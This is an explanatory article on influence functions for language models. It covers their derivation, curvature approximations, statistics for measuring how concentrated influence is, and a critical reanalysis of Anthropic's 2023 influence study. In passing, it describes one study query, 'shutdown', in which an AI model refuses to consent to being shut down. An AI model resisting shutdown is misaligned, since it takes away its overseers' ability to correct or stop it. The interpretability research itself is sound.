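# How concentrated the influence of training documents is in large language models

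## What an influence score measures and how it is computed

Large language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Training data attribution is the attempt to trace an output back to the text that made it likely. Its methods give each piece of training text a number for its effect on the output, and researchers can use the distribution of those numbers to study whether the output depends on a handful of documents or on millions. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that a small fraction of the data makes up most of the influence, but that any one document contributes far less than the information in a typical sentence.

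An influence score estimates how much the log-probability of a query's completion would change if training included one more copy of a document. A query is a prompt together with a completion, such as "The first President of the United States was" followed by "George Washington". A document here is one unit of training text that receives a score, usually a sequence of about 512 tokens.

### From retraining to a formula

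The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, retrain the model, and compare the two models on the query. This method, called the leave-one-out counterfactual, requires a full training run for each document, so it is infeasible for any large model.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought into machine learning a method from robust statistics that dates from the 1970s. The method uses calculus to work out how the trained parameters would move if a document's weight changed by a tiny amount, which takes less computation than removing the document and retraining the model.

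Write θ for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on document z (a measure of how badly the model predicts it), and J(θ) for the average loss over all N training documents. Training, in the ideal case, finds the parameters θ* that make J as small as possible. Now give document z an extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

The best parameters now depend on ε, so call them θ*(ε). At a minimum the gradient is zero:

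∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The chain rule turns the first term into H · dθ*/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The second term leaves only ∇L(z, θ*), because everything else in it still carries a factor of ε. So

H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

That is the movement of the parameters. To get the movement of the output, let f(θ) be the log-probability of the query's completion and apply the chain rule once more:

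df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The influence score is minus the product of the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the document gradient. Adding one copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N, so the predicted change in log-probability is the score divided by N. Removing a copy corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change has the same size but the opposite sign.

The document gradient, with its sign reversed, is the direction in which training on that document pushes the parameters. It tends to be long when the model predicts the document badly. The query gradient measures how sensitive the completion is to each parameter. The inverse Hessian comes between the two gradients and converts the push into an actual displacement, taking into account how all the other documents constrain the parameters. Koh and Liang describe this constraint as the "resistance" of the other training points.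 When the rest of the data hardly constrains a direction, a small push moves the parameters a long way, and a document that pushes in that direction gets a high score.

An invented example with two parameters shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 1,000 documents and H is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5, so the loss curves sharply along the first parameter and gently along the second. The inverse of H is then diagonal with entries 0.25 and 2. Suppose also that the query gradient is (3, 1).

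| Document | Loss gradient | Displacement, −H⁻¹∇L | Influence, df/dε | Same sum without H⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−4, 1) | (1, −2) | 3 − 2 = 1 | 11 |
| B | (−1, −1) | (0.25, 2) | 0.75 + 2 = 2.75 | 4 |
| C | (2, 0.5) | (−0.5, −1) | −1.5 − 1 = −2.5 | −6.5 |

Dividing by 1,000 gives scores of 0.001, 0.00275 and −0.0025. Multiplying the two gradients together without the curvature would make A look almost three times as influential as B. With the curvature included, B has a much higher score than A, because A's large push is mostly along the steep direction, where the other documents keep the parameters from moving far.

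### What the formula estimates in a real network

The derivation assumes that the gradient is exactly zero and that the loss curves upward in every direction. Neither assumption holds for large networks. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting. Many different parameter settings can also fit the data equally well, so the Hessian has flat directions and therefore no inverse. The loss may even curve downward in some directions.

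So what does the formula estimate when its assumptions fail? Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified a different target, which they named the proximal Bregman response function. In plain words, it goes like this. Take the trained model as it stands and give one document a little extra weight. Then find the parameters that fit that document better, while paying a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the training data and another for moving the parameters away from their current values. (The Bregman divergence is the measure of change in the predictions, and "proximal" refers to staying close by.)

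The construction works because both penalties are zero at the current parameters. With no extra weight on any document, the model is therefore already at the exact optimum of this altered problem, however early its training stopped, and there is something to differentiate. The result has the same form as before:

−∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation of H that treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, and I is the identity matrix. The damping term λ sets the strength of the penalty on moving the parameters. G has no negative eigenvalues for the losses that language models use, so adding λI with λ > 0 guarantees that the inverse exists.

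The choice of damping value λ can change how documents rank. If G equals H in the two-parameter example, documents A and B tie at about 1.67 when λ = 0.5. At any larger λ, A overtakes B, because heavier damping reduces the effect of differences in curvature.

Bae and colleagues tested influence estimates against both targets by training five networks on images of handwritten digits, removing random training images one at a time, and comparing the predicted change in test loss with the actual change. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from scratch and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the proximal Bregman response function. Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 with retraining for a small image network, but their test was easier because they checked the 100 images with the largest estimated influence and restarted training from the existing parameters instead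 of from scratch. Both papers found close agreement with retraining for logistic regression, where the loss has a single minimum.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the poor correlation to training noise, rather than to the formula measuring something different, because two runs on identical data differ by more than the effect of one document. It also proves that, for long enough training and under fairly mild conditions, differentiating through the training run gives the influence function formula, apart from movement along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof does not require the loss to have a single minimum.

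An influence score is a local measure of how much a finished model would shift if a given document counted slightly more in training, with everything else held roughly fixed. It is much less informative about the model that training without the document would have produced. Each score covers one document, so a statement such as "the top one percent of documents hold a third of the influence" rests on adding up many separate small estimates. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists the tendency to miss group effects among the known weaknesses of the leave-one-out target itself.

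### Approximating the curvature

For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian and its Gauss-Newton version each have a billion rows and columns, or 10¹⁸ entries. Storing either matrix at four bytes per entry takes four million terabytes. Inverting it takes roughly 10²⁷ operations, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the matrix's width.

Earlier work avoided forming the matrix by solving iteratively for the product of its inverse and a single gradient. This can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and must be repeated for every query. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced this procedure with a curvature approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which let them score documents for models of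 up to 52 billion parameters.

EK-FAC first treats the layers of the network as independent, which gives each layer its own block of curvature and ignores the interactions between layers. Even one block is too large to store. However, the gradient of a layer's weights at each token is the product of the signals entering the layer and the gradients arriving at its outputs. If these two are statistically independent, the block is the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a layer with d inputs and e outputs, this means storing d² + e² entries instead of (d·e)² (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs would need about 285 million numbers instead of 4.5 million billion. The inverse splits in the same way, so it is enough to invert the two smaller matrices.

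The independence assumption is crude, so EK-FAC adds an eigenvalue correction. Each small matrix has eigenvectors, directions along which it only stretches, and together these define a set of directions for the whole layer. EK-FAC keeps those directions but replaces the amounts of stretch implied by the Kronecker product with measurements of how much the gradients vary along each direction. In language models, the small matrices also treat the tokens of a sequence as unrelated. The measured values partly correct this second simplification because they use the gradient of the full sequence.

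Damping then only requires adding λ to each measured value. Grosse and colleagues set λ for each layer to a tenth of that layer's average measured value. To apply the inverse to a gradient, the program rotates the gradient into the eigenvector directions, divides each component by its damped value, and rotates the result back.

Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. They acknowledge that this probably misses some patterns of influence. Fitting EK-FAC also takes a lot of time and storage up front. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that this is worthwhile only when many scores are needed, a condition that concentration studies meet because they need millions.

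### The sign and unit of a score

Influence scores are measured in nats, the unit of natural-log probability. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.72. A score of 0.1 corresponds to multiplying the probability by about 1.11, and a score of −0.1 by about 0.90. These scores already include the division by N.

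Negative scores are unavoidable. The probabilities of all possible continuations of a prompt add up to one, so a document that makes one continuation more likely must make others less likely, often including the completion in question. Document C in the example has a negative score because its push moves both parameters in the direction that lowers the query's log-probability. Signs can also differ between papers because they track different quantities. Koh and Liang track the loss on a test example, which falls as log-probability rises, so a helpful document has a negative value in their formula.

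Long or surprising completions have more log-probability to gain, which makes raw scores hard to compare across queries. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore divide each score by the information content of the completion, meaning its negative log-probability in nats. A completion to which the model gives a probability of one in a thousand contains about 6.9 nats. This changes every score for a given query by the same factor, so it has no effect on how concentrated that query's influence is. (Rescaling each document's gradient separately is another matter, and does change the distribution.)

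### Why studies score only a sample

Multiplying the inverse curvature by the query gradient first saves a great deal of computation, because this happens once per query and each document then requires only one gradient and one dot product. The gradient takes most of the computation, since it requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, the same as training on that document. Scoring every document in the corpus thus costs about as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars for 2023 models, and a naive approach would repeat that expense for each query.

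Storing the document gradients for reuse does not help, since each one is as large as the model and reading it from disk takes longer than recomputing it. Grosse and colleagues instead compressed the query gradients. They replaced each processed query gradient with a low-rank approximation, a much smaller summary of the same matrix, with almost no loss of accuracy. In a talk on the work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) said that about 50 queries could then share a single pass over the documents. Ruis and colleagues used about 80 queries per pass.

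Sharing a pass reduces the compute per query but not the compute for the pass itself, so researchers shorten the pass by scoring only a candidate set. This set is either a random sample of the corpus or a selection filtered for word overlap with the query. Ruis and colleagues used 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, drawn from across pretraining. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, a sample that size would cover a quarter of one percent of the text. Their curvature approximation involved more than 300 billion numbers, but the document gradients were still the bottleneck. In 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues still scored only a subsample, of about 5 million sentences, even though their models were far smaller.

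## Statistics that summarize concentration

A scan of five million documents produces five million scores for each query, and any claim about concentration requires reducing them to one or two numbers. Several statistics can do this, but they sometimes rank two queries differently by concentration.

### Five statistics on ten scores

Suppose ten documents have the following influence scores for a query, in thousandths of a nat:

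40, 20, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2.

The scores add up to 100, so each is also a percentage of the total. The number of documents scored is n, and pᵢ is the share of document i, which is its score divided by the total.

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. Here, the top document has 40% of the influence and the top three have 70%. The cutoff can also be a percentage, so in a list of ten the top 10% is one document. This statistic is the easiest to understand, but it doesn't show how influence is divided within the top group or outside it.

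Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of wealth. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, write it as

G = 1 − 2 Σ p₍ₖ₎ (n − k + ½)/n.

The weighted sum for the ten scores is 0.242, so G = 1 − 0.484 = 0.516. G is 0 when all scores are equal and 1 − 1/n when one document has all the influence.

The inverse sum of squared shares is an effective number of documents:

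N₂ = 1/Σ pᵢ².

If m documents have equal shares and the rest have none, each share is 1/m, the squares add up to 1/m, and N₂ is m. The squares in the example add up to 0.2258, so N₂ = 4.43, and the list is as concentrated as one with 4.43 equally influential documents. Physicists use the same quantity. *Critical--localized reentry under periodic spacer control* (2026) uses it to count the sites in a chain that a quantum state effectively occupies.

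The exponential of the entropy is a second effective number:

N₁ = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

N₁, the exponential of the entropy, also equals m for m equal shares. The entropy of the ten scores is 1.83, so N₁ = 6.23. N₁ is never smaller than N₂, because N₂ squares the shares, which gives more weight to the largest ones.

The tail exponent α describes how quickly documents become rarer as scores rise, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The fitting formula below gives α = 1.88 for these ten scores.

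Now compare a second invented list, with one score of 46 and nine scores of 6. It also adds up to 100.

| Statistic | Graded list (40, 20, 10, …) | One large score (46, then nine 6s) | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 40% | 46% | One large score |
| Top-3 share | 70% | 58% | Graded |
| Gini coefficient | 0.516 | 0.360 | Graded |
| N₂, inverse sum of squares | 4.43 | 4.10 | One large score |
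| N₁, exponential of entropy | 6.23 | 6.53 | Graded |
| Fitted tail exponent α | 1.88 | 5.91 | Graded |

Even the two effective numbers differ, because N₂ depends mostly on the largest score, while N₁ is also sensitive to how evenly the remainder is spread across the smaller ones. The formula for the exponent returns 5.91, but this value means very little because nine of the ten scores are equal.

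The statistics also respond differently to the size of the scan. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini coefficient met all of them. One criterion is that duplicating the whole list should leave the measure unchanged. Duplication doubles both effective numbers, so a comparison between scans of different sizes should divide them by the number of documents. Another is that adding zeros should increase measured concentration. Adding ten documents with no influence to the graded list would raise its Gini coefficient from 0.516 to 0.758 but leave N₂ at 4.43. The Gini coefficient therefore depends heavily on how many irrelevant documents a study includes, which seems a drawback for influence scores.

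### Power laws and how to fit them

A power law is a distribution whose density is proportional to x^(−α) above some minimum value x_min. In full,

p(x) = ((α − 1)/x_min) · (x/x_min)^(−α).

Integrating this density gives the probability that a score is at least x, which is (x/x_min)^(−(α−1)). With α = 3, multiplying x by 10 divides this probability by 100.

*Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) explains that the m-th moment, the average of x to the power m, is finite only when α is greater than m + 1. The mean is therefore finite only when α is above 2, and the variance only when α is above 3. Any actual set of scores has a finite variance, but when the variance of the underlying distribution is infinite, the sample variance never settles on a fixed value and tends to keep rising as researchers score more documents.

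Some authors define α as the exponent of the cumulative probability instead of the density, which makes it smaller by one. Grosse and colleagues give a formula of this kind, but their rule for when moments are infinite is the one for density exponents, so their exponents are probably density exponents. The difference matters for the value of 2.28 that they report for one query, because the variance is infinite if this is a density exponent and finite if it is a cumulative one.

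Researchers often sort the scores and plot each against its rank, with both axes logarithmic. Among n documents in the tail, a fraction r/n score at least as high as the document at rank r. Setting r/n equal to (x/x_min)^(−(α−1)) and solving for x gives

x = x_min · (r/n)^(−1/(α−1)),

which is a straight line with slope −1/(α − 1). The slope is −1 for α = 2, −0.5 for α = 3 and −0.33 for α = 4, so a steeper line means a heavier tail. Ruis and colleagues report average slopes between −0.32 and −0.38 (and confusingly call the slope itself α), which correspond to density exponents of about 4.1 and 3.6.

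The standard way to estimate α is maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed scores most probable. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, give the estimate as

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min),

with a standard error of about (α̂ − 1)/√n. For the graded list with x_min = 2, the logarithms add up to 11.41, so α̂ = 1 + 10/11.41 = 1.88, with a standard error of 0.28. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations, so this only illustrates the arithmetic. For 500 documents and α = 3 the standard error would be about 0.09.

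Fitting a straight line by eye or by least squares can give a badly wrong exponent. In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen repeatedly drew 10,000 values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. A line through the logarithmic histogram gave 1.59 on average, and maximum likelihood gave 2.50. Regression on a rank plot, the method that Ruis and colleagues applied to their top 500 documents, gives a much closer estimate. In a similar test by Clauset and colleagues it gave 2.487, but the reported standard error was only 0.0003, so the estimate was more than forty standard errors from the true value.

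The fit also needs a starting point, x_min, since few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Clauset and colleagues try each possible x_min and keep the one that minimizes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative curves. They find this works well with about 1,000 or more observations in the tail. The two large influence studies instead fitted a power law to the top 500 documents.

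The same distance can be used to test whether a power law is plausible. The researcher generates many artificial datasets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and counts how often the artificial distance is larger than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if it is larger in a tenth of cases or fewer. Refitting each dataset is essential because textbook tables assume that the exponent was known in advance, so a test based on them rejects too rarely.

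Passing the test is weak evidence of a power law when the tail contains few values. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal (a distribution of values whose logarithms are normally distributed). All three samples looked roughly straight on log-log axes, and on average the test rejected none of them. They conclude that a straight line is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a power law.

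A lognormal density can look straight on log-log axes because its slope changes slowly. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the slope is −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ². With the values that Clauset and colleagues used (μ = 0.3, σ = 2), the slope goes from −1.60 at x = 15 to −2.18 at x = 150. The top 500 documents usually span little more than this tenfold range. With α = 3, for example, the highest score is about √500, or 22, times the lowest.

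Whether influence scores follow a power law or a lognormal matters for extrapolation. A lognormal has finite variance for any σ, so its largest scores eventually stop dominating as the number of documents grows. Grosse and colleagues found that a power law fitted most of their queries better than six alternatives, including the exponential and Weibull distributions, but the six did not include the lognormal.

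More sophisticated tests may not settle the matter. Sormunen, Leskelä and Saramäki (2024), in *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions*, found that two leading methods estimate the exponent fairly well from partial data but often misclassify the type of distribution. The sampling they studied distorts the distribution, which a random draw of documents would not do, but they attribute most of the false positives to the methods also failing on the complete data. An exponent from an influence study therefore describes reasonably well how the top scores fall off, but it is poor evidence about documents that nobody scored.

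### Reference values for a reported share

Whenever scores vary, the largest ones hold more than a proportional share, so a reported share needs a baseline for comparison. A useful one is a normal distribution centered on zero, which many small independent effects in both directions would produce. The top fraction q of its positive scores holds exp(−t²/2) of the positive total, where a normal variable falls more than t standard deviations from zero, in either direction, with probability q. For q = 1%, t is 2.576 and the share is 3.6%.

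For an exponential distribution, the share is q(1 + ln(1/q)), which is 5.6% when q = 0.01. For a power law, it is q^((α−2)/(α−1)). *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review by Newman, uses this formula to show that the richest 20% would hold about 86% of all wealth if α were 2.1. For a lognormal, the share is Φ(σ − z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the point that a normal variable exceeds with probability q. None of the cited papers calculates these values for influence scores.

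| Distribution of the positive scores | Share of top 1% of positive scores | Share of top 5% of positive scores | Share of top 1% of all documents, if half are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal centered on zero | 3.6% | 15% | 6.7% |
| Exponential | 5.6% | 20% | 9.8% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9.2% | 26% | 15% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 64% | 48% |
| Power law, α = 4 | 4.6% | 14% | 7.4% |
| Power law, α = 3 | 10% | 22% | 14% |
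| Power law, α = 2.5 | 22% | 37% | 27% |

The last column is higher because, when half the scores are positive, 1% of all documents is 2% of the positive ones. Ruis and colleagues count percentages of the positive documents, while Grosse and colleagues refer to the top percentage of sequences in the scan, which seems to mean all of them. A reader who confuses the two could mistake ordinary noise for concentration, since 6.7% looks like nearly twice the normal baseline.

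A large share can arise without a power law, as the lognormal with σ = 2 shows. A power-law tail can also come with a small share. With α = 4, the top 1% holds less than under an exponential distribution, because a pure power law has no scores near zero, which leaves more of the total to documents outside the top group. Real influence scores mostly lie near zero, and the power law describes only their extreme tail, so putting a fitted exponent into the share formula is a mistake. *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (2026) states that the inequality also depends on how many orders of magnitude the power law covers.

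The influence scores measured by Ruis and colleagues have a heavier tail than an exponential distribution, even though the top 5% of documents hold no more of the total than they would under one. They mention that this top 5% holds 20% of the positive influence, which is exactly the share an exponential distribution would give. The score at rank r among n exponential values is roughly proportional to ln(n/r), so among 2.5 million positive documents it would fall from 14.7 at rank 1 to 8.5 at rank 500, an average slope of about −0.09 on the rank plot. The slopes they measured are around four times as steep.

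For linear regression, there is a formal test of whether the largest influence is excessive. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, derive the distribution that the maximum influence should follow under ordinary sampling variation. This distribution depends on whether the data have heavy tails. The derivation relies on an exact influence formula for least squares, and language models have no equivalent formula.

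### Positive and negative scores

The scores so far have all been positive, but in practice many are negative, so computing a share requires a rule for the denominator. The usual rule is to discard the negative scores and divide by the sum of the positive ones. Grosse and colleagues call this "a very crude measure" and suspect that it understates concentration. If part of the distribution behaves like a random walk, with documents raising and lowering the probability in ways that largely cancel, the denominator includes the increases but not the decreases that offset them, which makes the top documents' share smaller.

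If five million documents each have an influence score of +s or −s at random, the positive scores add up to about 2.5 million times s, while the net effect is typically around √5,000,000, or 2,236, times s. The positive total is then over a thousand times the net effect.

There are three obvious alternatives: dividing by the net sum, by the sum of absolute values, or by the sum of squares with the top score squared too. The table applies all four rules to the top document of the graded list, first alone, then with ten documents at +5 and ten at −5, and finally with ten documents at −9 instead. (No cited paper makes this comparison.)

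| Share of the top document (score 40) | Positive sum | Net sum | Absolute values | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded list alone | 40% | 40% | 40% | 71% |
| With ten at +5 and ten at −5 | 27% | 40% | 20% | 58% |
| With ten at −9 | 40% | 400% | 21% | 52% |

The net sum handles cancellation correctly in the second row, since the twenty added documents have no combined effect. But when the negative scores nearly offset the positive ones, the denominator approaches zero and the share becomes absurd. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the documents add up to zero. Each score is the same linear function of its document's gradient, so the scores for the entire corpus also add up to zero. (Equivalently, duplicating every document would not change the best parameters.) Real models stop short of the minimum and studies score only a sample, so the net sum will not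 be exactly zero, but it is still a poor denominator.

Absolute values avoid this instability and treat harmful documents as influential too, which is reasonable if the question is which documents matter at all. However, when a positive and a negative score cancel, absolute values add both to the total. Squaring gives small cancelling scores less weight, but the result is no longer a fraction of a quantity measured in nats. No denominator makes it possible to distinguish a small real effect from noise, so it would help if studies reported the negative total alongside the positive one. Grosse and colleagues say they know of no good way to correct the problem, and Ruis and colleagues repeat the warning when reporting their own percentages.

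### Effective numbers in larger scans

For scores with a finite variance, N₂ grows in proportion to the number of documents scored. It is about 64% of the number of positive documents for normal scores and 50% for exponential ones. When α is below 3, N₂ no longer grows in proportion to the number of documents.

To see why, write N₂ as (Σx)²/Σx². If α is between 2 and 3, the mean is finite, so the sum of n scores grows in proportion to n. The sum of squares has no finite average to settle around, and a few of the largest scores make up most of it. The largest of n scores grows like n^(1/(α−1)), a result that *Condensation phenomena in fat-tailed distributions* (2013) states with an α smaller by one. The sum of squares therefore grows like n^(2/(α−1)), and

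N₂ grows like n² / n^(2/(α−1)) = n^(2(α−2)/(α−1)).

For α = 2.5, the effective number grows as the 2/3 power of the number of documents scored, so scoring ten times as many documents multiplies it by only 4.6. For α = 2.2, the power is 1/3 and the factor is 2.2. With α = 2.5, going from a scan of five million documents to a full trillion-token corpus, about 400 times as large, would raise the effective number about 54-fold. No cited paper makes this calculation for influence scores, and it assumes that the same power law holds for the unscored part of the corpus.

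Below α = 2 even the mean is infinite, and the effective number stops growing with n. A single term can then hold a substantial part of the sum, as *Participation ratio for constraint-driven condensation with superextensive mass* (2017) describes. In *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, Nguyen (2018) proves that in very large samples the largest term's share falls steadily as the tail exponent rises.

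An effective number that depends on a few scores is also only as reliable as those scores. If the top score in the graded list were 80 instead of 40, N₂ would drop from 4.43 to 2.78, and N₁ would drop proportionally less, from 6.23 to 4.52.

Top-percentage shares have a related weakness. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, show that under power-law tails the share measured in a sample tends to be too low, varies a lot between samples, and rises with sample size. Two scans of different sizes can therefore give different concentrations for the same query and corpus. They also show that averaging the shares of separate groups tends to give a lower figure than pooling them, so a study that measured code and web text separately and then averaged the results would probably understate the overall concentration.

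### What influence papers report

Papers on influence in language models use few of these statistics. Grosse and colleagues report the tail exponent and the share of positive influence held by the top percentages of documents. Ruis and colleagues report rank-plot slopes, cumulative shares, and the total influence per nat within each top percentage. The total influence per nat measures how much influence the top documents have rather than how concentrated it is, since influence on a query can be weak overall but highly concentrated.

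More recent papers mostly evaluate whether the top documents are the right ones. Sindlinger and colleagues report how many of the top ten documents for a query contain the grammatical construction under study. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) checks predicted scores against models retrained on different subsets of the data. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) gives the mean and standard deviation of the scores of ten retrieved examples, and warns that looking only at the most influential example can be misleading. These figures can't be converted into a top-k share because they leave out the total.

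Gini coefficients and effective numbers of documents are hard to find in this literature, although Grosse and colleagues use a similar statistic for tokens. To flag suspicious results, they take the influence of each token in a document and divide the square root of the sum of squares by the sum of absolute values. This ratio equals 1/√N₂, where N₂ is the effective number of tokens, so their cutoff of 2/3 corresponds to 2.25 tokens. Applying the same formula to documents would require only the scores they had already computed.

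## The first large measurement: Anthropic's 2023 study

The claim that a small fraction of documents accounts for much of the influence on a language model's output goes back to an Anthropic study that Grosse and colleagues published in August 2023. Until then, the largest model to which anyone had applied influence functions was an image model with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and asked, among other things, whether an output draws mainly on a handful of training sequences or combines information from many. Ruis and colleagues have since found a similar power-law pattern among the top-ranked documents for two other models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues have shown in a controlled test that high influence scores tend to fall on relevant training data, though less reliably for facts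 than for some grammatical constructions.

### Models, queries and scan

The study covered four transformer language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The queries ranged from simple facts (completing "Water is composed of" with "hydrogen and oxygen") to code, mathematics and role-play. Many of the completions came from an early AI assistant, a fine-tuned model larger than any of the four. The scores therefore describe how pretraining made a response possible, not why the assistant gave it instead of another.

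To study concentration, the researchers scored over five million sequences of 512 tokens each, about 2.6 billion tokens, without filtering them by content. They did this partly to learn how large an unfiltered scan must be to match a filtered one, which scores only sequences that share words with the query. Filtering takes much less compute but biases the results. They fitted a curve to the highest scores and extrapolated to estimate how many sequences they would need to scan to find ten that scored at least as high as the top ten in the filtered set. For most queries, the estimate was about five million, and for their other experiments they scanned at least ten million.

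For the 52-billion-parameter model, the researchers had to simplify further by splitting each of EK-FAC's small matrices into two blocks and ignoring the interactions between them. This slightly lowered the agreement with full EK-FAC in a test on the smallest model. Among the language models, they compared EK-FAC scores with the proximal Bregman response function only for the smallest, on five queries. The concentration results come from the 22- and 52-billion-parameter models, so they depend on the approximation being as accurate at those sizes.

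### The tail of the top 500 scores

For eight queries on the largest model, Grosse and colleagues fitted a power law to the 500 highest scores, or the top 0.01% of the scan, and for most of the queries it fit better than the alternatives. They give exponents for three queries: 2.1 for "paperclips_large", 2.28 for "shutdown", in which the assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, and 2.57 for "water", the fact quoted above. They report that the fitted power laws for these three have infinite standard deviation, and that those for the other queries typically have infinite third or fourth moments.

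The evidence for the power law is more mixed than the main text suggests. According to the main text, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test fails to reject the power law, but the appendix reports rejections for two of the eight queries, "objective" and "water", both with a p-value of 0.01. A third query, "superintelligent", has a p-value of 0.10, which is exactly the threshold. Clauset and colleagues reject at 0.1 or below, which would make this a third rejection, but *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), which applies the same test to networks, rejects only below 0.1. The other five p-values are between 0.43 and 0.92.

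Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the two clear rejections. If all eight tails really followed power laws, each test would have about a 1.5% chance of a p-value that rounds to 0.01 or less. The chance of two or more such values in eight independent tests would be

1 − 0.985⁸ − 8 × 0.015 × 0.985⁷ ≈ 0.006.

No cited paper makes this calculation, and the tests are not fully independent because all eight queries share the same candidate documents. The rejection for "water" matters most because it is one of the three queries for which the study claims an infinite standard deviation. If the tail isn't a power law, we can infer little about its variance from the exponent of 2.57.

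### Two conventions for the exponent

The paper's claim that the standard deviations are infinite also depends on how α is defined. In its formula, α is the exponent of the cumulative distribution, but its rule for infinite moments applies to the exponent of the density. All three reported exponents lie between 2 and 3, where the variance is infinite if α is the density exponent and finite if it is the cumulative one.

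The convention also affects how quickly the scores should fall. Among 500 scores, the highest is typically about 500^(1/(α−1)) times the lowest if α is a density exponent, and about 500^(1/α) times the lowest if α is a cumulative exponent. The ratios in this table are calculated from the reported exponents and do not appear in the paper.

| Query | Reported α | p-value | Variance, density convention | Variance, cumulative convention | Highest ÷ 500th score, density | Highest ÷ 500th score, cumulative |
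|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paperclips_large | 2.1 | 0.60 | Infinite | Finite | 284 | 19 |
| shutdown | 2.28 | 0.92 | Infinite | Finite | 128 | 15 |
| water | 2.57 | 0.01 | Infinite | Finite | 52 | 11 |

The density convention is more likely. Grosse and colleagues cite the method of Clauset and colleagues, who define α by the density. Grosse and colleagues also require α to be greater than 1, which is necessary for a density exponent, while a cumulative exponent only has to be greater than 0. The simplest explanation is that their formula mistakenly uses −α as the power instead of −(α − 1).

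Sampling error can't account for the difference. With 500 scores, the standard error of a density exponent of 2.57 is 1.57/√500, or about 0.07, and it is smaller for the other two. All three estimates are therefore at least six standard errors below 3. If α is a density exponent, the claim of infinite variance holds for the curves fitted to "shutdown" and "paperclips_large", but only for the curves, since nobody has observed the scores beyond the end of the scan.

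### The share held by the top 1%

The exponents describe only 500 sequences per query. To measure concentration across the whole ranking, the researchers used the 22-billion-parameter model and calculated the top sequences' share of the total positive influence. The top 1% accounted for between 12% and 52%, depending on the query.

If the 1% refers to all scanned sequences, and half of them have positive scores, a normal distribution would give a share of 6.7% and an exponential distribution 9.8%. The low end of the range, 12%, is only a little above the exponential value and below the 15% for a lognormal with σ = 1, so at least one query showed little more concentration than a distribution without a heavy tail would produce. The high end, 52%, exceeds the 48% for a lognormal with σ = 2. If the 1% refers to positive sequences only, the exponential value drops to 5.6%, and the low end is about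 twice that.

Another way to see the gap is to compare averages. Under the same assumption, the top 1% of all sequences is 2% of the positive ones. When this group holds 52% of the influence, its average score is (52/2) ÷ (48/98), or about 53 times the average of the other positive sequences. When it holds 12%, the ratio is about 7. (This, too, is a calculation that the paper does not make.)

Anthropic summarized the study as finding that a small fraction of the data makes up most of the influence. That describes the upper end of the range much better than the lower end, since the top 1% of sequences makes up more than half of the influence for only some queries. Even 1% is a large number of sequences, 50,000 out of five million. If influence were equally concentrated in a corpus of a trillion tokens, the top 1% would contain almost 20 million sequences.

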